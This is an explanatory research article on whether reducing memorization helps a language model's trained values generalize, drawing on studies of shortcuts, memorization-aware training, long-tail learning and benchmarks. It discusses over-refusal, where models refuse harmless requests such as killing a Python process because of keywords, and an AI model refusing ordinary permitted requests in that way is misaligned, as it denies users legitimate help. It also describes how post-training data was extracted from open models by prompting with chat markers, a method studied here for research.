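# Does reducing memorization make the values a model learns generalize more robustly?

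## What memorization, generalization and learned values mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such networks learn from examples. When the network makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units (its weights, or parameters). Developers teach good conduct in the same way, rather than programming it rule by rule. They collect examples in which an assistant turns down a dangerous request or admits that it does not know something, and train the model to respond similarly. The examples can never cover every situation the model will meet in use, so developers rely on generalization, meaning correct behaviour on cases outside the training data. But a model can also get its training examples right by memorizing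 them one at a time, so developers cannot tell from a good score on those examples whether it has memorized them or learned to generalize.

Suppose three models are trained on data that pair the question "How do I kill a person?" with a refusal, and all three refuse it after training. The lookup model has stored the question with its refusal. The keyword model refuses any request that contains the word "kill". The harm model refuses a request if answering it would help someone do harm. All three respond correctly to this question, so we can distinguish them only by how they respond to new requests.

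| New request | Lookup model | Keyword model | Harm model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the best way to kill my boss?" | answers | refuses | refuses |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" (stop a running program) | answers | refuses | answers |
| "How do I make my neighbour's brakes fail?" | answers | answers | refuses |

Each request allows only two outcomes, so it takes at least two requests to separate the three models. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test suite built on this principle. It pairs 250 harmless prompts whose vocabulary resembles that of harmful ones with 200 harmful prompts that differ from them by minimal edits, such as "kill a person" in contrast to "kill a Python process". Röttger and colleagues attribute needless refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words, which is the keyword model's fault. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*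 (2026) applies the same logic to motives. The researchers fine-tuned models on cases that fitted two motivations equally well, then tested them on episodes where the two lead to different actions.

A real network may memorize some training examples, react to keywords in most requests and respond to actual harm in a few, so the practical question is how much each contributes to its behavior.

### Three senses of memorization

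Researchers use the word "memorization" for at least three different things, and results about one do not carry over automatically to the others.

The simplest kind of memorization is verbatim. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) call a string *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if *s* follows some *k*-token string *p* in the training data and the model, always choosing the most probable next token, produces *s* when given *p*. For example, if the data include "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. By this measure, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had memorized at least 1% of its training text.

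Verbatim tests take little compute, but they can both miss memorized text and flag text that wasn't memorized. They miss memorized text when the prompt is too short. On a sample that over-represented repeated passages, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes the more general point that a model can encode a sequence that no prompt reliably brings out, so a failure to reproduce a sequence is weak evidence that the model didn't memorize it.

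The opposite error is to count text as memorized when the model could have worked it out. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected sequences that a model completed word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some remained in the data as near copies or shorter fragments, and others were predictable, such as counting patterns. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion without retraining a model. A model may continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", but that name is a common placeholder, likely after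 many other openings. They therefore compared the probability of each continuation after its own opening with its probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label memorized were consistent with the continuation simply being common.

The counterfactual sense deals with this problem directly, by asking what would have happened without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorization of a training example *x* as

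$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\,[M(A(S),x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin S}\,[M(A(S),x)]$$

Here *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on it, and *M* is that model's performance on *x*. The left-hand term is the expected performance when *x* is in the training set, and the right-hand term is the expected performance when it is not. If models that saw a document predict 90% of its tokens correctly and models that never saw it predict 30%, the score is 0.6. If both groups predict 90% correctly, the score is zero, even if the model can recite the text fluently.

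Zhang and colleagues estimated the scores by training 400 small models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models therefore trained on any given document, and the other 300 did not. Among news articles, an unusual report in capital letters scored 0.65. Automatically generated notices about stock options, which differed only in the company and the figures, scored below 0.04, because a model trained without one notice learns the same wording from the rest.

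A low counterfactual score shows that the model does not depend on that particular example, but when the examples are about conduct, the model may still not have learned the principle behind them. If thousands of examples in a safety dataset ended with the same refusal phrase, each would get a low score for the same reason the stock-option notices do, even though the model might have learned only that phrase.

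The third, looser sense is approximate semantic memorization, in which a model reproduces the content or template of a training example without its exact words. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every verbatim copy and found that small changes to the style of a prompt still drew out memorized information. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, measured this looser kind with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. In one example, the OLMo 2 13B model generated a multiple-choice arithmetic problem that nearly matched a training example, differing in the wrong options and some of the surrounding wording. The character-by-character similarity was 0.699,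 well under the usual threshold of 0.9, but the embedding similarity was 0.986, above the 0.95 that Barbero and colleagues required. Embedding similarity catches copying that string matching misses, but it has no counterfactual check, so a problem in a very common format might score high even if the model had never seen that instance.

The counterfactual sense of memorization matters most for learned values. In this sense, a model memorizes a training example when it fits the example through details specific to it, so that it does well on that example only because the example was in its training data.

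### Shortcuts, core features and exceptions

The lookup model fits this definition, but the keyword model doesn't, because it has stored no particular request. Its rule also applies to requests that weren't in its training data, so it does generalize, but in the wrong way.

The keyword model relies on a shortcut, also called a spurious feature, which is a surface feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The core feature is the one that determines the right answer, in this case the harm that an answer would help someone do. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with photographs of cows and camels. If most of the cows in the training set stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, a classifier can label most of the photographs correctly using the ground (the shortcut) instead of the animal (the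 core feature).

A cow on sand is an exception, a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In safety data, an exception could be a request to kill a Python process, paired with a helpful reply. The keyword rule fails on this example, so training pushes the model to correct the error. The model can either learn the core feature or keep the keyword rule and memorize the exceptions. Either option gives a perfect score on the training data. Bayat and colleagues analyse a simple formal model in which the network memorizes the exceptions, after which training no longer pushes it to learn the core feature.

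### How developers train a model

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, which gives it its command of language and most of its knowledge. The largest model described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Many developers add a mid-training stage with the same objective but a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text.

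In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply requests with the responses they want, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. The desired text is part of the data, so the model can succeed by copying it.

Preference training uses data that pair two responses to each request with a judgement of which is better. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes one method, which first trains a separate reward model to give every response a numerical score and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that response *y*⁺ is judged better than response *y*⁻ is σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)), where *r* is the score and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs,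 without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning (RL) raises the probability of a model's own responses when they score well. Unlike SFT, RL therefore gives the model no response to copy. The score may come from a reward model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

The order of post-training stages varies. Barbero and colleagues report that OLMo 2 went through SFT on 939,000 examples, then DPO on 378,000 and then RL on about 30,000. *K2-Horizon* reports that post-training of its largest model began with RL, which produced five specialists that were merged into one model, and ended with SFT. We may therefore learn little from an experiment on one stage about a model that still has other stages to go through.

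Memorization and shortcuts can enter at any of these points, including the reward model. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) applied the counterfactual formula to pairs of responses that people had ranked. They trained the same reward model separately on 25 subsets of the data, and each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from five. In one dataset, the responses came from 21 chat models. The reward models learned a shortcut by associating the style of certain chat models with human approval, and they memorized the exceptions, in which people had preferred the other response. This is the same pattern as in the cow and camel photographs, but in data that developers could use to teach a model what people want.

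### What counts as a value

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's assistant Claude, defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. It identifies values from observable patterns in the responses and makes no claims about the model's intrinsic properties. For example, if a user complains of a mismatch at work and the assistant suggests proactively reshaping the role, the response expresses "personal agency". *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) also treats values as behavioural traits that a model can express in its text, on the grounds that frameworks for human values presume an agent with coherent preferences about the world.

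A value here is a disposition visible in a model's behavior. The harm model values avoiding harm if, across a wide range of requests, it refuses based on how harmful a request is, not how it is worded. This implies nothing about whether the model has beliefs or inner experience.

A model's statements about its values are weak evidence of such a disposition, because a model can memorize the statements too. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) therefore measures values by the actions models choose in dilemmas. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) treat a value as a function that maps each scenario to one action. They use scenarios in which two values lead to different actions, since a choice that both values support doesn't show which one the model learned.

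Value generalization is acting on a trained value in situations unlike those in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution. It is a matter of degree. For example, a model that learned honesty from customer-service chats might stay honest when answering medical questions but not when working as an autonomous agent. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues use the similar phrase "alignment generalization" to mean how training a model on one value affects its adherence to other values. A model can generalize well in one sense and badly in the other.

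### The hypothesis in three claims

The idea that less memorization would give a model sturdier values is a chain of three claims.

1. Models memorize the examples that developers use to teach them values.
2. This memorization displaces the learning of the value itself.
3. Reducing the memorization makes the model learn the value.

Measurement can settle the first claim, and Barbero and colleagues extracted a good deal of post-training data from open models. But they use "alignment data" broadly, to include mathematics and reasoning problems as well as data that teaches a model how to behave.

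The second claim is more doubtful as a general rule. *Memory Dial* (2026) increased the pressure on small language models to memorize a set of repeated benchmark questions. Accuracy on those questions rose substantially, while accuracy on unseen questions stayed flat. The questions tested knowledge and common sense rather than values, and the extra pressure applied only to the repeated questions, but the result shows that a model can memorize more without generalizing less. Memorization seems to displace generalization only under some further condition, such as when a shortcut already accounts for most of the data.

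The third claim does not follow from the other two. If the keyword model can no longer store exceptions, it may learn to track harm. It may just as well keep its keyword rule and still refuse to help with Python processes, while also getting training examples wrong. Evidence for the claim therefore has to show better behavior on new cases, not just less measured memorization.

Developers can reduce memorization in four ways. All four make individual examples harder for the model to store or keep, but none identifies which feature is the core one.

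- Regularization is any pressure in training that favours simpler or smaller changes to the model over a closer fit to the examples.
- Deduplication removes exact or near copies from the training data, so that the model does not meet the same example again and again.
- Forgetting is the loss of learned material during further training, and it helps only if the details of single examples fade before the general pattern does.
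- Limited capacity means giving the model, or the part of it that fine-tuning can change, too few parameters to store many separate examples.

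## Why memorizing exceptions can leave a shortcut in place

Bayat and colleagues prove that memorizing the exceptions to a shortcut can keep a simple classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) from learning the core feature, and they build a training method on this result. Both their evidence and the evidence for caution about the result come from theory and from classifiers of images and short texts. None of this work tests the values of a language model, so any lesson about values rests on analogy.

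### A core feature, a shortcut and noise

In the formal model, each input has three parts:

$$x = (x_y,\; \gamma x_a,\; \epsilon)$$

In the cow and camel example, the label *y* is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature *x_y* is a number that scatters around *y*. The shortcut *x_a* scatters around *a*, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The last part, *ε*, is a list of *d* random numbers that differ between examples and are unrelated to the label, like the arrangement of pebbles in one photograph. The factor *γ* enlarges the shortcut, so the classifier learns it faster. In the simulations of Bayat and colleagues, *γ* is 5 and the ground matches the animal in 90% of the training examples. In the test examples, the ground matches the animal only half the time, so it carries no information about the label.

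The classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies each part of the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. Training repeatedly moves the weights *w* in the direction opposite to this gradient:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - t_i)\,x_i + \lambda w$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *p_i* is the probability that the classifier gives to "cow" on example *i*, and *t_i* is 1 if the animal is a cow and 0 if it isn't. The term *λw* comes from weight decay, a form of regularization that penalizes the squared size of the weights. Each example's effect on the weights is proportional to its error, *p_i* − *t_i*. Once the classifier gives the correct answer a probability near 1, that error is almost zero and the example has almost no further effect.

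Training begins the same way whether or not the classifier can use the noise. The shortcut is large, so the classifier soon uses the ground to get most examples right, and those examples then have less effect on training. The classifier still makes large errors on the exceptions.

Suppose first that the noise is negligible. The classifier can then distinguish a cow on sand from the other animals on sand only by the animal itself. Training on the exceptions keeps shifting the classifier toward the core feature until that feature outweighs the shortcut, and accuracy on new examples approaches 100%, even for cows on sand.

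Now suppose the classifier can use the noise. When *d* is much larger than log *n*, the noise in any two photographs is nearly unrelated, so the classifier can add a weight that corrects its answer on one photograph and barely affects any other. It can correct every exception this way, which leaves no training errors to push it towards the core feature. A new photograph has new noise, so none of these corrections apply to it. Bayat and colleagues prove that the classifier's answer on new photographs then matches the shortcut with probability approaching 1.

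The proof assumes a linear classifier, unlimited examples, weight decay that shrinks towards zero, and a shortcut that is strong relative to the noise. It therefore shows that memorization can keep a model from learning the core feature, but not how often this happens in large networks.

The good result without noise also depends on correct labels. In a separate experiment, Bayat and colleagues trained networks to predict a number from a core feature when the training targets contained random errors. Without example-specific noise, the network distorted its whole function to fit the errors and generalized very poorly. With a very small amount of noise, it used the noise to memorize the errors and still predicted well on new inputs. With ten times as much, it relied on the noise and learned only part of the true function. Human labellers make mistakes in safety data too, and a model that can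 memorize a mistake as an isolated fact may distort its general rule less.

### A worked example with 1,000 requests

A safety dataset might contain 1,000 requests, each labeled by whether the model should refuse it. Most requests with a sensitive word such as "kill" are harmful, but some are not.

| | Contains the word | Doesn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (refuse) | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless request (answer) | 50 | 450 |

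The keyword rule is right on 900 requests. It is wrong on 50 harmless ones, such as the question about the Python process, and on 50 harmful ones, such as the question about the neighbour's brakes.

If the model can memorize these 100 exceptions, it can keep the keyword rule and still score 1,000 out of 1,000. On new requests in the same proportions, it will get about 90% right, which may look good. On new requests that resemble the exceptions, it will get none right. If the word is equally common in harmful and harmless requests, it will do no better than chance.

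If the model can't memorize the exceptions, the keyword rule gets only 900 examples right, and training keeps adjusting the model's weights to reduce the 100 errors. If the model can judge harm accurately, it can eliminate those errors by switching to the harm rule. Otherwise, its score will stay near 900, but the developer can at least see the problem in the training score.

With no exceptions, all 500 harmful requests contain the word and none of the 500 harmless ones do. The keyword rule and the harm rule then both classify all 1,000 requests correctly. Neither rule leaves anything to memorize, so preventing memorization doesn't affect which one the model learns, and that must depend on something else.

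Regularization may well lead the model to rely on the shortcut. In the formal model with *γ* = 5, without the noise and the scatter, the smallest weights that give every training example a score of 1 on the correct side are 1/26 on the core feature and 5/26 on the shortcut. Because the shortcut feature is also five times larger, it supplies 25/26 of the score. On a new exception the two features disagree, so the score is 1/26 − 25/26, which is on the wrong side. The developer needs examples in which the word appears without the harm or the harm without the word, and limiting memorization cannot supply them.

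### Memorization-aware training

Memorized answers don't help a model on examples it hasn't seen, so its predictions on those examples show where a shortcut fails. Bayat and colleagues' method, memorization-aware training (MAT), uses these predictions to change what a second model has to learn.

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train a network on each, with a procedure called cross-risk minimization (XRM) that encourages both networks to rely on shortcuts.
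2. Let each network predict the labels of the half that it didn't train on.
3. Compare these predictions with the true labels and convert them into realistic probabilities. In the dataset of 1,000 requests, the networks would call a request harmful whenever it contained the word. They would be right on 450 of 500 such requests, so each of the 500 gets a probability of 0.9 for "harmful" and 0.1 for "harmless".
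4. Train a new network, and add the logarithms of these probabilities to its scores before calculating its error.
5. Stop when accuracy on a separate validation set no longer improves for the group of examples on which the network does worst.

The correct label for the question about the Python process is "harmless". If the new network has learned nothing yet, the added logarithms give that label a probability of only 10%. To raise it to 90%, the network's own score for "harmless" must exceed its score for "harmful" by about 4.4. A harmful request that contains the word starts with 90% on the correct label, so it has little effect on training. Because the added term already accounts for the shortcut, the network gains much more by learning whatever explains the exceptions than by learning the shortcut itself.

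In a small demonstration with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, Bayat and colleagues found that shifting the scores, as the method does, changed the classifier that training eventually reached, while counting the exceptions more heavily changed only the path training took.

The researchers tested MAT on four standard datasets. In Waterbirds, a model classifies pictures of birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the shortcut is the background of water or land. In CelebA, it judges whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, it judges whether a comment is toxic. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the model does worst. All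 the methods in the table train without group labels. For the first three columns of results, the researchers used group labels on the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and for the last three they had none.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary | MAT | Best rival | Ordinary, no group labels | MAT, no group labels | Best rival, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
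| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 66.4 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 54.3 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 67.9 | 73.0 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 72.2 |

MAT's improvement is very large on CelebA and much smaller on the two text datasets. On Waterbirds, logit correction (90.5%) and automatic feature reweighting (90.4%) did better than MAT. Both also use a first model's failures to guide later training. Without group labels, MAT improved results on CivilComments by only 0.9 percentage points, little more than the variation between repeated runs. A rival method that used XRM to infer the groups and then trained for the worst-performing one gained 5 points. MAT also lowered average accuracy on three of the datasets, most on Waterbirds, from 97.3% to 90.4%.

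Bayat and colleagues then estimated the counterfactual memorization of each training example in Waterbirds. Under ordinary training, memorization was higher for the exceptions than for the majority. Under MAT, it was lower overall and similar for both groups. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that reducing memorization caused the improvement, since learning to recognize the bird also reduces how much a network must memorize the picture. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) prove that, in two simplified types of network, memorization of features unrelated to the label weakens as generalization improves.

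MAT also uses information about which examples contradict the shortcut, which general limits on memorization lack. Weight decay and early stopping were also available for the ordinary networks in the comparison. Bayat and colleagues searched the same range of weight-decay strengths for both methods, and ordinary training still reached only 47.2% on CelebA.

### A bias against memorizing can favour the shortcut

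Discouraging memorization is different from preventing it. An overparameterized network has more than enough parameters to fit all its training examples, so it can reach a perfect training score in many ways. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that training tends towards the solution that memorizes the fewest examples, which may be the shortcut.

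The argument depends on how reliably the model can detect each feature. A model can detect the word "kill" almost perfectly, but harm depends on context and intent, and the model will sometimes misjudge it. Suppose the harm rule is wrong on 20% of every group in the dataset of 1,000 requests. Each rule then gets some examples wrong, and a model using that rule must memorize them to get a perfect score.

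| Training set | Unexplained by the keyword rule | Unexplained by the harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests | 100 | 200 |
| Only the 900 that fit the keyword rule | 0 | 180 |
| 200 requests, 50 from each group | 100 | 40 |

On the full dataset, the keyword rule needs half as much memorization as the harm rule. A learner biased against memorizing will therefore favour the keyword rule and store the 100 exceptions.

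Sagawa and colleagues make this precise for a linear classifier with many noise features. Among all the classifiers that fit the training data, training converges to the one with the smallest weights. They compare classifiers that use only the shortcut with classifiers that use only the core feature:

$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,\frac{n_{\text{exceptions}}}{\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c_3\,\frac{n}{\sigma^2}$$

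The left side of each inequality is the squared size of the weights, *σ*² measures the strength of the noise, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are constants. The squared size grows with the number of exceptions if the model uses the shortcut, and with the size of the whole dataset if it uses a noisy core feature. When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut needs smaller weights. Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, so it doesn't automatically work against the shortcut.

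Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They trained networks of different widths on CelebA, giving examples from small groups more weight so that every group had equal influence. The narrowest network couldn't fit all its training data, and its error on the worst group in the test set was 25.6%. Wide networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%, despite a lower average error. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a classifier too small to fit all the training data and 42.4% for classifiers large enough to fit it.

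In simulations, large capacity hurt performance on the worst group only when a reliable shortcut had few exceptions. When the shortcut was pure noise, or the exceptions were as common as the majority, the largest models did best on that group.

These results partly agree with those of Bayat and colleagues. In both, a model that cannot store the exceptions may have to learn the core feature. But Sagawa and colleagues found that small models also did badly on the worst group unless the exceptions were given more weight. In the example of 1,000 requests, a small model can't store the examples its rule doesn't fit, so they become errors. The keyword rule still does better, with 100 errors against 200 for the harm rule. If each exception counts nine times, to make up for exceptions being a ninth as common, the keyword rule has a weighted error of 900 and the harm rule only 360. Limiting capacity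 therefore helps here only if the developer also gives the exceptions more weight.

Sagawa and colleagues recommend discarding most of the majority instead, as in the last row of the table. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than the narrow network's 25.6%, with about the same average error. The large network had plenty of capacity to memorize, but it did better because memorizing the exceptions was no longer the easiest way to fit the data.

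Rare moral situations may well meet both conditions that make the shortcut attractive, because cases where the usual cue misleads are uncommon in most datasets and judging them takes more context than spotting a word. If the result carries over to language models, discouraging memorization in general could make a model rely more on the cue. Collecting more of the rare cases, or reducing the number of ordinary ones, would be safer because the cue would then explain less of the data.

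### Some rare cases can be learned only by memorizing them

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, raises a different objection, that a model without memorization would be less accurate than it could be. Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail are rare, so many will appear exactly once in a dataset of *n* examples.

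A single example might come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/*n*, in which case similar examples will probably appear again. It might also be an outlier so rare that nothing similar will ever appear again. One example isn't enough to distinguish these two cases. A model that ignores all such examples will fail when similar ones do appear, so it has to memorize the outliers as well.

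Feldman puts a price on each example that the model fails to fit:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons the model gets wrong}$$

A singleton is an example that is the only one from its subpopulation, and *τ*₁ is the average frequency of subpopulations that appear exactly once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

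Here *α* is the frequency of a subpopulation, and *α*(1 − *α*)^(*n*−1) is proportional to the chance of seeing it exactly once. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning each is the only example from its subpopulation. A model that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimal error, which is roughly 15% for a task with ten classes.

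The same reasoning applies to some incorrect labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be right than any alternative, the model does best to memorize it, even though some such labels will be wrong. When an example has many similar ones in the training data, the model can work out the correct label from those, and memorizing a wrong label may do harm.

Experiments in image classification support this. In follow-up work, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang identified memorized examples in several standard datasets and found a mix of mislabelled images, outliers and unusual but correctly labelled images. Removing these examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs in which a memorized training image helped the model classify one visually similar test image and had no significant effect on the rest.

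Limiting memorization also increases error more for some groups than for others. Feldman compares two groups with 5,000 subpopulations each, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000. If training on an example can raise the model's chance of labelling that example correctly by no more than one half, the extra error is about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. A developer who checked only the average error would largely miss the harm to the smaller group.

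*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how relevant the theory is to more typical datasets, and adds that memorizing can hurt when many labels are wrong.

Memorizing examples can also help a model handle inputs that don't closely resemble any single one of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained small networks to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once in training. The test paired two of these characters in new combinations. A network that processed each image separately and summed the results had a test loss (a measure of error) of 0.18 when it memorized the training data. Weight decay strong enough to prevent memorization raised the test loss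 to 2.87, although the training loss was still only 0.02. Memorization did not help a network that mixed the three images together from the start, which had a test loss of about 23 either way. Zhou and colleagues note that memorization could hurt if the rare features came with a shortcut.

Feldman and Bayat et al. reach opposite conclusions about memorization because they assume different things about the examples. Bayat et al. assume that the core feature determines the right answer even for an exception. The model memorizes the exception through noise that no other example shares, so memorizing it doesn't improve predictions on other examples. Feldman assumes that the model can't work out the answer from the rest of the data, and that fitting one example also improves its predictions on others from the same subpopulation.

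A model may or may not need memorization to handle a rare moral situation. Suppose that in one training example, the assistant helps a user mislead an abusive former partner about where the user lives. If other examples have taught the model to weigh honesty against serious harm, it can reach this answer without memorizing the example, and Feldman's argument doesn't apply. If nothing else in the data shows that protecting someone can justify deception, the model has to learn that from this example alone. Limiting memorization might then remove the lesson without changing the model's behavior on common requests.

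Storing the example also doesn't guarantee that the model will handle similar cases better. If it has tied the answer to the exact wording of the request, it will be no better at helping a witness who needs to hide from a gang. One memorized case could improve its behavior in many others if it has tied the answer to the danger the person is in.

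## How much alignment data models memorize, and how to test what they learned

Researchers measure memorization by comparing a model's output with its training data. A model that can recite its training examples has stored them in some form, but the recitation doesn't show how the model would act in a situation the examples don't cover. Testing whether a value generalizes therefore requires new cases in which the value and a surface cue lead to different choices.

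### Extracting post-training data from open models

Chat models use special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and developers usually introduce these markers only in post-training. Barbero and colleagues therefore guessed that a model given only the marker that opens a user's turn would produce text resembling its post-training data. They generated a million samples this way from OLMo 2 13B and used an embedding model to find the closest match for each among the 939,000 SFT examples. They counted a sample as memorized if its similarity to that match exceeded 0.95. This threshold is fairly strict. It excluded a problem about friends sharing a 16-slice pizza, which scored 0.94 against a training problem about a 24-slice pizza, although both problems are solved the same way.

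In a run of 100,000 samples, hardly any reached the usual string-matching threshold of 0.9, because the measure penalizes long texts and small changes in numbers and formatting. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by a factor of at least ten. That factor depends on where they set the two thresholds, but a developer who checked only for matching strings would still miss most of the copying.

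They also searched the million samples for the best match to each training example. The model reproduced some examples much more closely than others. It was more likely to reproduce an example if the pretraining or mid-training data contained similar material, or if the same problem appeared in several versions. Such examples may well have low counterfactual memorization, like the notices about stock options.

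The most surprising result is that RL can make a model more likely to produce its training questions, even though RL rewards the model's own responses and never trains it to produce the questions. Barbero and colleagues sampled from Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained with RL on reasoning problems, and found that it reproduced some training questions word for word. They then compared the probability of each training question before and after RL. Many questions had become more likely, and the probability of some rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

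SFT usually trains a model only on the answers too, and Barbero and colleagues suggest how such training could still make it memorize the questions. Let *Q* be a question and *A* its answer. Let *g_A* be the direction of change in the weights that raises the answer's log-probability fastest (its gradient), and *g_Q* the same for the question. If *η* is the size of a training step, one step on the answer changes the question's log-probability by about

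$$\eta\; g_A \cdot g_Q$$

This product is positive when the change in weights that makes the answer more likely also makes the question more likely. The model then memorizes some of the question as a side effect. Barbero and colleagues present this as speculation and leave the cause of the RL result open.

Whether a model memorized a response matters more for its learned values than whether it memorized the question. If a model can recite a training question, it has memorized that situation, but we can't tell from this how it would respond there or elsewhere. The results from Barbero and colleagues also provide little evidence about values, because they count mathematics as alignment data. Most of the extracted examples they print are arithmetic or logic problems, and they give no separate rate for examples about honesty or harm.

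### Copying an example and learning its rule

Two of the extracted samples show that copying a training example is only loosely connected to learning the task in it. In one, the model reproduced the instructions for a training task, to round each number in a list to the nearest power of 2. Its list of four numbers differed from the one in the closest training example and included negative numbers, and the model rounded all four correctly. In the other, the model copied a question about the price of saris listed at 400 rupees after discounts of 10% and 5%. The training example gives the correct answer, 342, but the model wrote 324 in its working and chose the option 338.

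Both samples count as memorized, with similarities of 0.97 and 0.98. In the first, the model seems to have learned the rule as well as the wording. In the second, it reproduced the wording without either the rule or the stored answer. Similarly, a model that refuses requests because they are harmful and a model that had stored only one exchange could both recite "How do I kill a person?" along with the refusal.

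Barbero and colleagues also trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted samples and compared it with one trained on the original SFT data. The two models scored similarly on most of the eight benchmarks. The model trained on extracted samples did better at grade-school mathematics (78% against 74%) and worse at following instructions (50% against 66%). It therefore learned much of what the other model learned from the original data. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

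A lower memorization score is just as hard to interpret. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* notes that it is hard to design a measure of similar meaning that detects memorization without also counting generalization. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), weak steering against memorization reduced exact copying in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, but the share of outputs that closely resembled the training text without matching it rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of these may have been exact copies before steering changed a few words.

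Training after SFT can also change a model's behavior. *Where do LLM values come from*, a 2026 post, measured the values of OLMo 3 7B after successive stages of training. SFT made the model safer, but DPO then made it less safe. Counting the SFT examples that the finished model could recite would not have revealed this change.

### Separating a value from a surface preference

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests generalization directly. Each trial describes a fictional user who repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants. In every example, the chosen assistant has both a particular value, such as avoiding harm, and a particular surface feature, such as formal language. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose an assistant with only the value or one with only the surface feature.

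In one trial, the user is choosing an assistant for legal work:

| | One assistant | The other assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Four examples | Avoids harm, gives frequent updates (the user always chooses this one) | Corrects past errors, gives few updates |
| Test question | Avoids harm, gives few updates | Corrects past errors, gives frequent updates |

In the test question, a model that infers that the user cares about avoiding harm will predict the assistant on the left, while one that infers that the user likes frequent updates will predict the one on the right. The benchmark's score is the share of test questions on which the model predicts the choice that fits the value. The score would be 1 if the model always followed the value, 0 if it always followed the surface preference, and 0.5 if it guessed.

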